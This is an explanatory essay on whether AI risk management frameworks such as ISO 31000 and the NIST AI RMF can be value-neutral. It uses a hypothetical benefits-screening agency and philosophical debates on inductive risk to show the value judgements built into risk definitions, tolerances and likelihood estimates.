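# Hidden value judgements in AI risk management: can a risk process be neutral?

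## What is an AI risk management process, and what would it mean for it to be neutral?

AI risk management means working out how an artificial intelligence system could cause harm, judging how likely and how bad each harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Companies do this before they release a model, and public agencies do it before they let software help decide who receives a payment. Many written frameworks describe how to do it. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 of them, nine from government agencies.

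Much of the vocabulary of AI risk management comes from two documents. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, is a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. It covers every type of risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. ISO lists its standard for revision, and NIST is working on a new version of the AI RMF. Since an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies have written "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" in many documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order didn't change the legal definition, and Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*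 (2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI".

On one view, an AI risk management process is a neutral tool. The user sets the goals, and the process tracks what could go wrong in pursuing them. A civil-liberties lawyer and a budget officer could run the same process on the same system and disagree only about what to do with the result. On another view, the process has normative commitments of its own, meaning judgements about what is good, right or worth protecting, some of them stated and some built into the method. If that is right, the lawyer and the budget officer settle part of their disagreement, perhaps without noticing, when they agree on which process to use.

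### The cycle

Suppose a government agency pays a benefit to 200,000 people and wants an AI system to screen their claims. Under the ISO guidelines, the agency begins with what ISO calls scope, context and criteria. It decides which activities the assessment covers. It considers its surroundings (the law, public expectations, its contracts) and itself (its mission, budget and culture). Then it sets its risk criteria, which specify how much and what type of risk it may take in pursuit of its objectives, and how it will judge whether a given risk matters. The criteria also cover how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to determine the level of risk, and how to account for several risks that occur together.

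ISO says the organisation should set these criteria at the start of the assessment, but keep reviewing them. So the agency chooses how it will count a failure before anyone there has looked at how the system could fail.

Next comes risk assessment, which has three steps.

*Identification* means finding, recognising and describing the risks. The agency's staff might write down that the system could refuse valid claims, approve fraudulent ones, leak medical records, or break down in the week payments are due. ISO asks them to include risks whose sources the agency does not control, and to consider the limits of their knowledge and their own "biases, assumptions and beliefs".

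In the *analysis* step, the staff estimate the likelihood of each risk and the nature and size of its consequences, which many organisations call the impact or severity. ISO uses "likelihood" to mean the chance of something happening, whether expressed as a number or in a word such as "unlikely". The staff also assess how well existing safeguards work and how confident they are in their estimates. ISO acknowledges that differences of opinion, biases and perceptions of risk can influence the analysis, and asks analysts to document these influences and report them to whoever makes the decision. It also notes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which can be a problem when their consequences are severe.

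*Evaluation* means comparing the results with the criteria set at the start. The agency may then decide to do nothing more, keep its present safeguards, study the risk further, consider new measures, or rethink its objectives.

If the agency decides to act, it moves on to risk treatment. It can avoid the risk by not using the system at all. It can also remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely, reduce the consequences, share the risk (through insurance, for instance), or knowingly keep it. ISO also lists taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity. For the benefits agency, having a caseworker check every refusal would make wrongful refusals less likely, while paying claimants during an appeal would make each one less damaging. Some risk, called residual risk, nearly always remains, and the agency decides whether to accept it or treat it further. Consultation, monitoring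 and record-keeping go on throughout. ISO notes that the process is often presented as a sequence but is iterative in practice.

The American framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the same work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and organisational culture, and it runs through the other functions. "Map" establishes the context, identifies possible impacts and records the likelihood and magnitude of each, which is part of what ISO calls analysis. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing, metrics and monitoring, and "manage" uses the results to respond to the risks. NIST lets organisations pick the parts that suit them and does not intend the list as a checklist.

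NIST's treatment of risk tolerance matters a good deal for neutrality because each organisation sets the limit against which its own system is later judged. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST has organisations determine and document their tolerances during mapping. During measurement, one of the outcomes NIST looks for is a demonstration that the system's residual risk stays within those tolerances.

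### Two definitions of risk

The word "risk" itself has two main definitions in this literature, and they come from different trades.

Safety engineers define risk in terms of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many product safety standards: the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". By this definition, a ladder's risk depends on how likely people are to fall off it and how badly they are likely to be hurt, not on what its owner wants to achieve with it.

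ISO 31000 starts from objectives. There ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from what one expected, good or bad. A company that might sell twice as many ladders as it planned faces a risk in this sense too. Under this definition, what counts as a risk depends on what the organisation is trying to do. If the benefits agency has the objective of paying every valid claim, each wrongful refusal is a deviation from it. If its only objective were to stay within budget, a wrongful refusal would save money, and would turn up as a threat mainly through lawsuits and bad press. (ISO does push against so narrow a reading. It tells organisations to take account of their obligations and of the views of stakeholders, a group that includes anyone a decision affects.)

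NIST borrows from both traditions. *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's AI RMF, defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be positive or negative. For negative events, it defines risk as a function of the size and likelihood of the harm, which is close to the engineers' definition. It also lists who or what can be harmed, from individuals and communities to the environment and the planet.

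Touzet and colleagues reject the objectives-based definition for advanced AI because ISO 31000 deals with risks to an organisation, while the risks of advanced AI extend well beyond the developer to society. They add that many experts dislike counting good surprises as risks. Their first reason seems stronger, since a developer's objectives may not include the welfare of the people its system harms. The next section covers whether the harm-based definition is any freer of value judgements.

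"Combination", "composite" and "function" leave open how to put probability and severity together. The best-known way is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. This gives the expected harm:

expected harm = (probability of harm 1 × size of harm 1) + (probability of harm 2 × size of harm 2) + …

Neither the Guide 51 definition nor NIST's requires this formula. Another common tool is the risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by likelihood category and impact category.

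### Where the claim to neutrality comes from

In these texts, ISO and NIST make claims about who can use their frameworks and which decisions belong to the user. These claims are narrower than a claim that the framework is value-neutral, which neither organisation makes.

ISO's risk management guidelines are meant for any type of risk and any activity, and ISO writes that their application "can be customized to any organization and its context". The organisation using them supplies the values, since its risk criteria "should reflect the organization's values, objectives and resources". A hospital, a bank and an arms manufacturer can all follow the guidelines, and ISO expects their criteria to differ.

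NIST is more explicit about tolerance. The AI RMF can help an organisation rank its risks, but "it does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says organisations should take their tolerance from existing law, sector rules or professional requirements where there are any, and define a reasonable one where there are none. It then writes, "Once tolerance is defined, this AI RMF can be used to manage risks". The picture of the framework as a neutral tool rests mostly on this sentence, which suggests that someone else makes the value judgement, by setting a tolerance level, before the framework is applied.

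Touzet and colleagues similarly treat modelling AI risks as a technical question, but leave risk tolerance to policymakers because they consider it a subjective matter that calls for democratic deliberation. A later section covers who sets the tolerance in practice, and with what authority. Xia and colleagues examined 16 frameworks and classed 13 as usable in any region and 11 as usable in any sector. Five of the 16 had no explicitly stated guiding principles.

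NIST's own text suggests that the AI RMF contains values, even though it sets no risk tolerance. NIST describes the framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Three of these terms describe flexibility, but "rights-preserving" is a commitment that some governments would not share. NIST also lists privacy and fairness, with "harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It limits the risks users may accept by saying that where severe harms are actually occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some settings where nobody has resolved how to specify a tolerance.

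Recent politics also suggests that the choice of topics in a risk framework reflects values. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. The 2023 text, for example, asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they map, measure and manage AI risks. Whether or not the instruction was wise, it would be odd for an administration to give it if the topics carried no values.

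An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, probably gives a better description of what frameworks leave out. It argues that most AI governance frameworks identify what needs protection, such as rights, safety or democracy, but let each organisation direct its own efforts to reduce the risks. So the frameworks name some values but leave the user to decide how much each one counts when they conflict.

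### Three senses of "neutral"

Whether a risk process can be neutral depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have debated a similar question about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that free people will continue to disagree about religion and morality, so a state should rest its basic institutions on principles they could all accept despite their disagreements. Rawls was wary of the word "neutrality" because it can mean several different things. Three of these meanings are useful here, with some adjustment to apply them to frameworks instead of states.

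A framework is **neutral by silence** if it states no ranking of values and leaves that to its user. Anyone can check this by reading the document. The AI RMF is largely neutral in this sense on the single question of how much risk to tolerate. But this kind of neutrality is limited, because a framework can leave values unranked and still restrict the options. For example, a census form might not rank religions but list only six, and someone whose religion is missing would not consider the form very neutral.

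A framework is **neutral in justification** if one can defend it without relying on any one contested set of values. Charles Larmore, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), understood state neutrality roughly as a limit on the reasons a government may give for a policy, without any guarantee about how the policy turns out for each way of life. A government may build a road because people need to travel, but not because the road leads to a shrine of the true religion. Similarly, people of very different outlooks can accept a risk management practice on the grounds that organisations that write down what could go wrong are less often caught unprepared. Rawls's own theory is mostly neutral in this sense, though he did not claim that it was free of values. It rests on fairness and equal citizenship, which he thought citizens of a democracy could share. Neutrality in justification therefore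 allows a framework to have values, provided they aren't the ones in dispute.

Some philosophers thought even this was a mistake. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments should help people lead good lives, and that they cannot do so without judging which lives are good. Others doubted that the supposedly shared values really are shared. That second doubt applies to risk management too, because a framework's list of harms may look uncontroversial mainly to the people who wrote it.

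A framework is **neutral in effect** if people with different values can all express their concerns in it without distortion. This definition departs further from the one used for states, where neutrality of effect would mean that institutions make no way of life easier or harder to keep up than any other. Rawls thought this plainly out of reach. The requirement for risk management is weaker. Each person's concern must be able to enter the assessment in a form that the person would recognise, but the assessment need not give everyone what they want. For example, someone who objects that a system treats people with contempt should not have to restate the objection as a forecast of lost revenue to have it recorded.

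A framework can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. The census form is neutral by silence but not in effect. A framework that openly lists a dozen values and gives people room to argue from any of them is not silent, but it might be fairly neutral in effect. The AI RMF leaves risk tolerance to its users and contains the phrase "rights-preserving", but neither fact proves much about its neutrality. The first concerns silence on only one question, and the second leaves open whether a right such as privacy is a contested value or one that nearly everyone accepts.

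### Three systems with the same score

To test these ideas, suppose the agency that pays a benefit to 200,000 people can choose between three screening systems.

- System A wrongly refuses 200 claimants every year, at random.
- System B wrongly refuses nobody in most years, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it refuses everyone.
- System C wrongly refuses 200 claimants every year, all of them from one minority of 2,000 people.

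To keep the arithmetic simple, we count every wrongful refusal as the same amount of harm, so the total harm is the number of people the system wrongly refuses. For A and C, the expected harm is 200 people a year, because that number is certain. For B, it is the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability, 200,000 × 1/1,000, which is also 200.

The average risk to an individual is equal too. Under A, each claimant has a 200 in 200,000, or 1 in 1,000, chance of a wrongful refusal in a given year. Under B, the chance is also 1 in 1,000, since a claimant suffers only if the disaster happens. Under C, it is 1 in 10 for members of the minority and zero for everyone else, which averages 1 in 1,000 across all claimants.

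| System | Wrongful refusals | Expected harm per year | Average individual risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 every year, at random | 200 people | 1 in 1,000 |
| B | usually none, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 200,000 | 200 people | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 200 every year, all from a minority of 2,000 | 200 people | 1 in 1,000 |

Few people would call these the same system. An official who ran System B for thirty years would have about a 97 per cent chance of never seeing a wrongful refusal, while an official running System C would see the same small community come back every year.

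Neither ISO's guidelines nor the AI RMF requires the agency to rely only on expected harm and average individual risk. ISO asks for the nature of the consequences as well as their magnitude, and NIST warns that measurements can fail to account for differences between affected groups. But suppose the agency does reduce each system to these two figures and then sets its own tolerance, as the AI RMF allows. All three systems pass if it tolerates 250 wrongful refusals a year, and all three fail if it tolerates only 150. An official who is concerned about the concentration of harm in System C, or the small chance of catastrophe in System B, cannot separate that system from the others by raising or lowering the tolerance.

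## What does the word "risk" already assume?

The benefits agency had already described wrongful refusals as a risk before it compared its three screening systems. It could have called them a danger, an injustice or a breach of the law. Critics of risk management argue that the choice of word favours some conclusions, especially that the system should go ahead. Some of what they object to is part of the word's meaning, so no framework built on the word can easily avoid it. The rest comes from risk managers' habits, which they could change.

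### Whose objectives?

ISO measures risk against objectives that the organisation sets. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, found this a problem for European law. It observed that international standards work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisations using it, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act uses the engineers' harm-based definition.

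An older study found a similar split in the language of AI ethics. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined the code, checklists, worksheets and cards that companies and researchers publish to help developers with ethical problems. In May and June 2021 they searched Google as a practitioner might, with phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit", and followed up references in earlier surveys. They found 57 toolkits and kept 27, excluding, for example, those made for classrooms and those with little sign of use. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. Each researcher read a third of the toolkits closely, and the three then sorted extracts into themes.

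Toolkit writers who used the language of harm were mostly concerned with people outside the development team, and often acknowledged past harms to particular groups. Those who used the language of risk looked ahead to what might go wrong for the organisation building or deploying the system, including damage to its finances and reputation. A few wrote of opportunity instead, as in one guide that recommended "incentivizing risk professionals to act for quick business wins".

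Wong and colleagues chose their toolkits for variety, not as a representative sample, and they don't report how many used each vocabulary. They also collected the toolkits before NIST published its framework. The study is therefore good evidence that people used the two words differently in 2021, but weak evidence of how common this was then or is now.

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, offers an explanation for the organisation's point of view. Risk regulation comes from several traditions. One is enterprise risk management, in which a company tries to reduce the risks it faces, and Kaminski traces NIST's framework to it. Another is the environmental impact statement in US law, which the public can read and dispute before a project begins. Both assess risk, but they serve different people. The organisation's viewpoint therefore comes from practice,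 and a framework can drop it and still use the word "risk".

The harm-based definition frees an assessment from the organisation's own aims, which is valuable, but the assessment still depends on value judgements. The definition needs a list of harms, and the meaning of "risk" does not provide one, so someone has to decide what deserves protection. Product safety engineers traditionally counted injury and damage, and EU legislators added fundamental rights.

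### Harm that has not happened yet

Kaminski points out that courts usually deal with harm that has already occurred, while a risk is a harm that has yet to happen. This assumption about timing is part of the word's meaning, so it would be strange to tell a woman whose claim the agency wrongly refused last year that she is at risk of that refusal.

Using the word "risk" becomes a problem when officials continue to use it after the harm has begun. Before System C launches, nobody knows which members of the minority it will wrongly refuse, though the total is certain to be 200. A year later, the agency could find out their names. If it still lists "wrongful refusal, high likelihood" in its records, it is describing harm that has already happened to 200 people as a probability.

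In "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner objected to the same habit in debates about pollution. He complained that people discussed cancers and birth defects with obvious industrial causes as if they were merely probable. One of his examples is Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State, where the geneticist Dante Picciano studied residents for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Picciano concluded that the chemicals might account for much of an apparent rise in chromosome damage, but urged caution because he had no control group from the same period. Winner thought this kind of scientific caution turned into a moral rule under which companies might dump chemicals recklessly, but nobody could act on the consequences until the research was beyond reproach.

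Picciano's caution was scientifically reasonable because he could not rule out other causes without a control group. What to do in the meantime is a separate question, and talking about risk doesn't commit policymakers to waiting. Kaminski treats the precautionary principle as one way of handling risk, and under it policymakers try to prevent serious harm even while the science is uncertain.

Kaminski notes that risk regulation often includes no way to compensate the people it fails to protect. If its risk process looks only forward, the agency could repair System C for next year's claimants without owing last year's claimants anything under that process. Other laws may provide compensation. None of the laws Kaminski reviews shields companies from lawsuits, although she doubts that American courts would compensate many of the privacy harms that AI causes.

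### Harm set beside gain

Winner's main argument is about what people concede when they agree to call something a risk. He describes a hazard as something people try to avoid or remove. If a deep pit lies open beside children's path to school, someone should fill it or fence it, and nobody would ask whether the pit has benefits. But people sometimes choose to take a risk, as investors, gamblers and football teams do, because they hope to gain from it.

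If people living near a factory agree to discuss its fumes as a "risk", Winner thinks they have tacitly accepted that the fumes must be judged in light of some good the factory brings, and that they share in that good. Scientists then disagree about whether the fumes cause cancer. Economists ask what filters would cost, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Psychologists wonder why people who drive cars should worry about air pollution. Each argument gives a reason to delay, which favours whoever already runs the factory.

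Winner thinks the bias comes from the everyday use of the word "risk". He does not accuse risk analysts of bad faith, and he admires some of their work. He compares an environmentalist who joins the debate to a newcomer to Las Vegas playing poker with a stacked deck, who is at a disadvantage even though nobody stacked it on purpose. He recommends keeping older names such as "pollution" and "toxic waste" wherever they fit. He makes an exception for cases of real uncertainty, and thought "risk" was the right word when scientists worried about accidents with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined in the laboratory).

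As a claim about English, this seems half right. Taking a risk suggests a hoped-for gain, but being at risk does not. Someone at risk of a stroke expects nothing in return. Even the Love Canal report that Winner quotes describes residents as "at an increased risk" of disease, which does not imply that they profited from the dump. In *ISO 31000*, an essay on the 2009 edition of the standard, John Adams collects dictionary definitions of risk as the chance of something bad. He objects that ISO, by including good outcomes, has given an ordinary word a private meaning.

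Winner's argument therefore applies better to the frameworks than to the word. Both ISO and NIST count opportunities as well as threats, and NIST defines risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk in order to achieve one's objectives, which is very close to what Winner thought the word "risk" implied. In the benefits example, however, claimants bear the main risk of a wrongful refusal, while the agency gets the savings. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and communities, but its definition of tolerance does not distinguish bearing a risk from imposing one.

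Declining to weigh harm against gain would not be neutral either. Fencing the pit also costs money, and we overlook the weighing only because the answer is obvious. Sometimes the people exposed to a danger also have the most to gain. A claimant who has waited three months for a first payment might accept a small chance of error to get a decision within a week. Winner's advice becomes less useful as the people who face the harm get more of the benefit.

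### A risk and a wrong

Some objections to a system do not depend on anything going wrong. Suppose the agency's software reads claimants' private messages to judge how honest they are. It never leaks a message or refuses a valid claim, and no claimant loses money. Many people would still say the agency had wronged all 200,000 claimants. Wronging someone here means treating them in a way they can rightly complain about, whether or not a further loss follows. It would also be odd to call reading the messages a "risk", because the agency has already decided to do it.

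Winner saw the same difference in genetic engineering. The possibility that a lethal germ might escape from a laboratory is a risk, but whether human beings should take control of their own species' evolution is a different kind of question. He feared a rule under which any new genetic design would go ahead quickly unless someone could show a substantial, quantifiable risk.

Kaminski similarly argues that legislators who treat the harms of AI as risks bring in "policy baggage", the tools and problems that risk regulation acquired in other fields. The tools work best on things that regulators can measure. It is easier to set a permitted level for a toxic chemical than to require a developer to make a system fair. Dignity and autonomy have no obvious unit of measurement. Discrimination is also hard to measure because lawyers disagree about what it is. Some think the law should treat everyone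 the same, and others think it should recognise that equal treatment can leave some groups worse off. A developer who picks a fairness metric takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without knowing it. Risk analysts also tend to think about whole populations, so they can overlook a grave harm to one person when many others benefit.

The EU is attempting this kind of measurement anyway. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems test them against technical standards and then attach the CE mark, a long-established sign that a product meets European safety rules. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had previously used the mark to show compliance with fundamental rights.

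A risk manager could reply that nothing prevents an assessor from listing "violation of privacy" among the consequences. That is true, and it is better than leaving privacy out. But the entry changes the objection. A claimant who said that the agency must not read her messages now finds a privacy impact rated three out of five, which the agency may reduce or accept. (An assessor could instead treat her right as a fixed limit on what the agency may do, which takes a different method from adding up scores.)

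The word "risk" covers the chance of wronging someone by accident. System C refuses only members of one minority. While nobody at the agency knows this, "risk of discrimination" describes the situation well. Once the agency knows and keeps the system running, it has made a decision about those people, and calling that decision a risk makes it look like bad luck.

### The option not to build

Kaminski also describes risk regulation as "techno-correctionist", a term she takes from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Regulators assume that a technology should be fixed so that it can be used, and seldom consider doing without it.

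The word "risk" does not commit legislators to allowing a technology. In the United States, a new medicine is banned from general use until the regulator decides that it is safe enough, and nuclear reactors are regulated the same way. Kaminski counts both schemes as risk regulation, and she acknowledges that the draft AI Act and a bill in Washington State contained outright bans. The final Act prohibits certain practices because their risks are unacceptable. She objects to the lighter form of risk regulation that legislators have mostly chosen for AI, which includes few bans and hardly any licensing.

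Voluntary frameworks also leave room for refusal. ISO includes avoiding a risk as an option, and NIST says to stop where the risk is unacceptable. NIST also makes everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool for a given context or purpose", and so whether to use it at all.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) asked for more than this when NIST's framework was still a draft. It credited NIST for mentioning "go/no-go" decisions and the ability to shut systems down, but thought the draft made ending a project look drastic when it should often be routine. A project might be ended because the system doesn't work, costs too much, or is slightly more opaque than a simpler method. The ACLU's example was software that detects fraudulent benefit claims. A government could spend millions on building it, millions on auditing it, and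 millions on people whose benefits it had unjustly denied. Doing without the software might cost less overall, even if the government paid out more in benefits.

The ACLU wanted organisations to record the alternatives they had considered, including those without AI, and to announce in advance what would make them abandon a system. It also asked NIST to publish case studies in which abandoning a system was the right outcome. Amazon, for example, had scrapped a hiring program that was inefficient and biased against women.

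NIST kept the draft's instruction to stop almost word for word in the final version, replacing "mitigated" with "managed". The word "until" in that instruction suggests that organisations will later resume. The instruction also would not stop a system that was fairly safe but pointless. Asking whether AI is appropriate or necessary would cover that case, but NIST leaves the answer to the people building and using the system.

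To answer it, the agency needs something to compare its systems with. Its choice between A, B and C leaves out having caseworkers review every claim, which favours the technology. NIST calls for a human baseline when AI replaces human work, but admits that this is difficult because people and AI systems perform tasks differently. Including the caseworker option would not always favour caution. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 50 people a year, all three systems are worse on expected harm. If they wrongly refuse 1,000, deciding not to build would mean 800 more wrongful refusals a year than any of the systems would be expected to produce.

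Much then depends on who has to be convinced. A drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell a medicine, but under a voluntary framework a company has to convince only itself. The ACLU thought it unrealistic to expect companies to give up the profit from a tool they had already invested in.

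## Can a likelihood be stated without a value judgement?

Once the benefits agency has decided which harms to count, it has to say how likely each one is. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this can be done without a value judgement. It looks like the least political part of the process. The chance that System B fails and refuses everyone should be the same for the civil-liberties lawyer and the budget officer, even if they disagree about how much a wrongful refusal matters.

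### How sure is sure enough?

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that a likelihood can't be stated without a value judgement in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

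Philosophers call this problem *inductive risk*: the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, with the costs of each error.

A little algebra makes the argument more exact. Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe. If the agency declares a safe system unsafe, that is a false alarm, and it costs F. If it declares an unsafe system safe, that is a miss, and it costs M. Correct answers cost nothing. Then:

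expected cost of declaring the system unsafe = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of declaring the system safe = p × M

The agency should declare the system unsafe when the first cost is lower than the second, which happens when

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

Suppose the lawyer and the budget officer both believe the engineers, who put the probability that a system is unsafe at 5 per cent. The officer thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and calls the system safe. The lawyer thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad, and calls the system unsafe. They agree on every fact about the system. (The formula assumes that both errors fit on one scale of cost and that the agency should minimise expected cost, which a later section examines. Rudner needs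 only the weaker claim that the threshold should move as the errors become more or less serious.)

### Judgements made before the final answer

Rudner's argument was about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends it to earlier stages of research. Its main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators then used to set limits on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. The toxicologists had fed rats dioxin for two years and examined their livers for tumours.

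Pathologists have assessed the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. The seven pathologists in the 1990 assessment could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they voted and counted four votes as a consensus.

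A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as harmless will probably miss some cancers. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and people may become ill as a result. If she treats every borderline slide as cancerous, industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but here the livers of the rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning, which revealed the doses.

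The same study did not settle whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

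Douglas accepts that wanting a hypothesis to be true is no evidence for it, and her argument doesn't apply where the chance of error is negligible or an error would affect nobody outside the field. She argues that the pathologists ought to have considered the consequences of their classifications, because they could foresee those consequences and were responsible for their choices like anyone else. She doesn't show that any of them did think about illness or industry's costs, and they may have classified borderline slides out of habit.

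People who test AI systems face borderline cases too. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency check 1,000 of a system's decisions and find 10 clear wrongful refusals and 20 more that they can't agree on. The error rate is 3 per cent if they count those 20 as errors and 1 per cent if they don't. If the agency's limit is 2 per cent, their choice determines whether the system passes.

### Reporting the probability and leaving the rest to others

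Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought Rudner's premise was false, because scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict on the batch is right for both. In his view, the scientist should tell them both the probability that the vaccine is safe and let each decide.

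In the benefits example, the engineers' job would end once they had reported 5 per cent. This is roughly how NIST's framework divides the work, since analysts make the estimates and someone else has set the tolerance.

Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 5 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. He seems right about belief, since a gambler can be willing to bet at 19 to 1 without first deciding whether those odds are correct. Jeffrey's argument still has defenders. *Inductive risk* (2022) concludes that an ideal reasoner, who always has exact probabilities, would not have to make value judgements of the kind that undermine value-free science, though in some cases she should make them. Hatchwell, in *Individual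 values and inductive risk*, also defends Jeffrey's reply.

Real analysts are further from this ideal. Jeffrey admitted "great difficulties" with his view, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. His reply also deals only with the last step. If the engineers calculate their 5 per cent from the reviewers' count of wrongful refusals, the number depends on how the reviewers treated the 20 disputed cases.

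### Hedging the claim

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that advisers can always weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. The reviewers, for example, can report 10 clear errors and 20 disputed ones. Advisers can also give a range, show the result under each plausible model, or make the claim conditional on an assumption they don't endorse. If they know very little, they can say so. Betz goes further than Jeffrey because none of these options requires a probability.

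His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its guidance for authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from barely understanding a process to having a full probability distribution for it, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

Douglas had objected to this kind of defence in her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), arguing that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, so the scientist must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that some hedged statements are about as certain as the fact that coal burns, so nobody needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong about them.

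I think Betz has the better argument, but hedging has drawbacks. If an assessment involves ten choices with two reasonable options each, there are 1,024 combinations, and no official will read them all, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to track every uncertainty, and treats value-free science as an ideal to approach. A hedged claim can also be too weak to be useful. "It is possible that this system will wrongly refuse many people" is true of Systems A, B and C. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and the trade-off between saying more and reducing the risk of error seems to be one of them.

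"Beyond reasonable doubt" is an odd standard for a defender of value-free science to choose, since criminal courts use it because they think a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the same algebra as before gives a conviction threshold of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Betz could drop the legal phrase and instead require claims to be as secure as everyday facts, but then fewer useful claims would qualify. Stephen John's reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, adds that even the IPCC must "translate" its claims.

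### From a belief to a box on a form

Katie Steele thinks advisers make value judgements when they communicate their beliefs. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), she agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. These scientists have to express their beliefs in a form that others can use, often a short list of coarse categories. When a belief doesn't fit neatly into one category, the adviser's choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

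Some recent methods for assessing AI involve this kind of conversion. Probabilistic risk assessment, a technique from the nuclear and aerospace industries, estimates how likely chains of events are to end in disaster. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors put the likelihood and severity of each risk into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little history to support a precise number. Assessors also have to document their evidence and assumptions. BenchRisk (Sean McGregor and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's process to the benchmarks that developers use to test language models. It lists ways a benchmark can mislead people and scores how much various countermeasures reduce the likelihood or severity of each.

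Suppose the agency uses bands that each cover a factor of ten. System B's chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, which falls on the line between "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100". The expected harm is between 20 and 200 wrongful refusals a year in the lower band, and between 200 and 2,000 in the higher one. An engineer who is unsure which band to choose has good reason to ask what will happen if she chooses the wrong one.

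The agency could spare her the choice with a rule that borderline cases always go in the higher band. She would then make no value judgement, but whoever wrote the rule would have decided to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

Steele's argument is weaker if the form lets the engineer do more than tick a box. The engineer could write "about 1 in 1,000, on the boundary", and the official would lose no information. Much of the problem therefore comes from the design of the form, which agencies can change. Some rounding will remain in any report short enough to read, but it matters only when it moves a system across a threshold that someone will act on.

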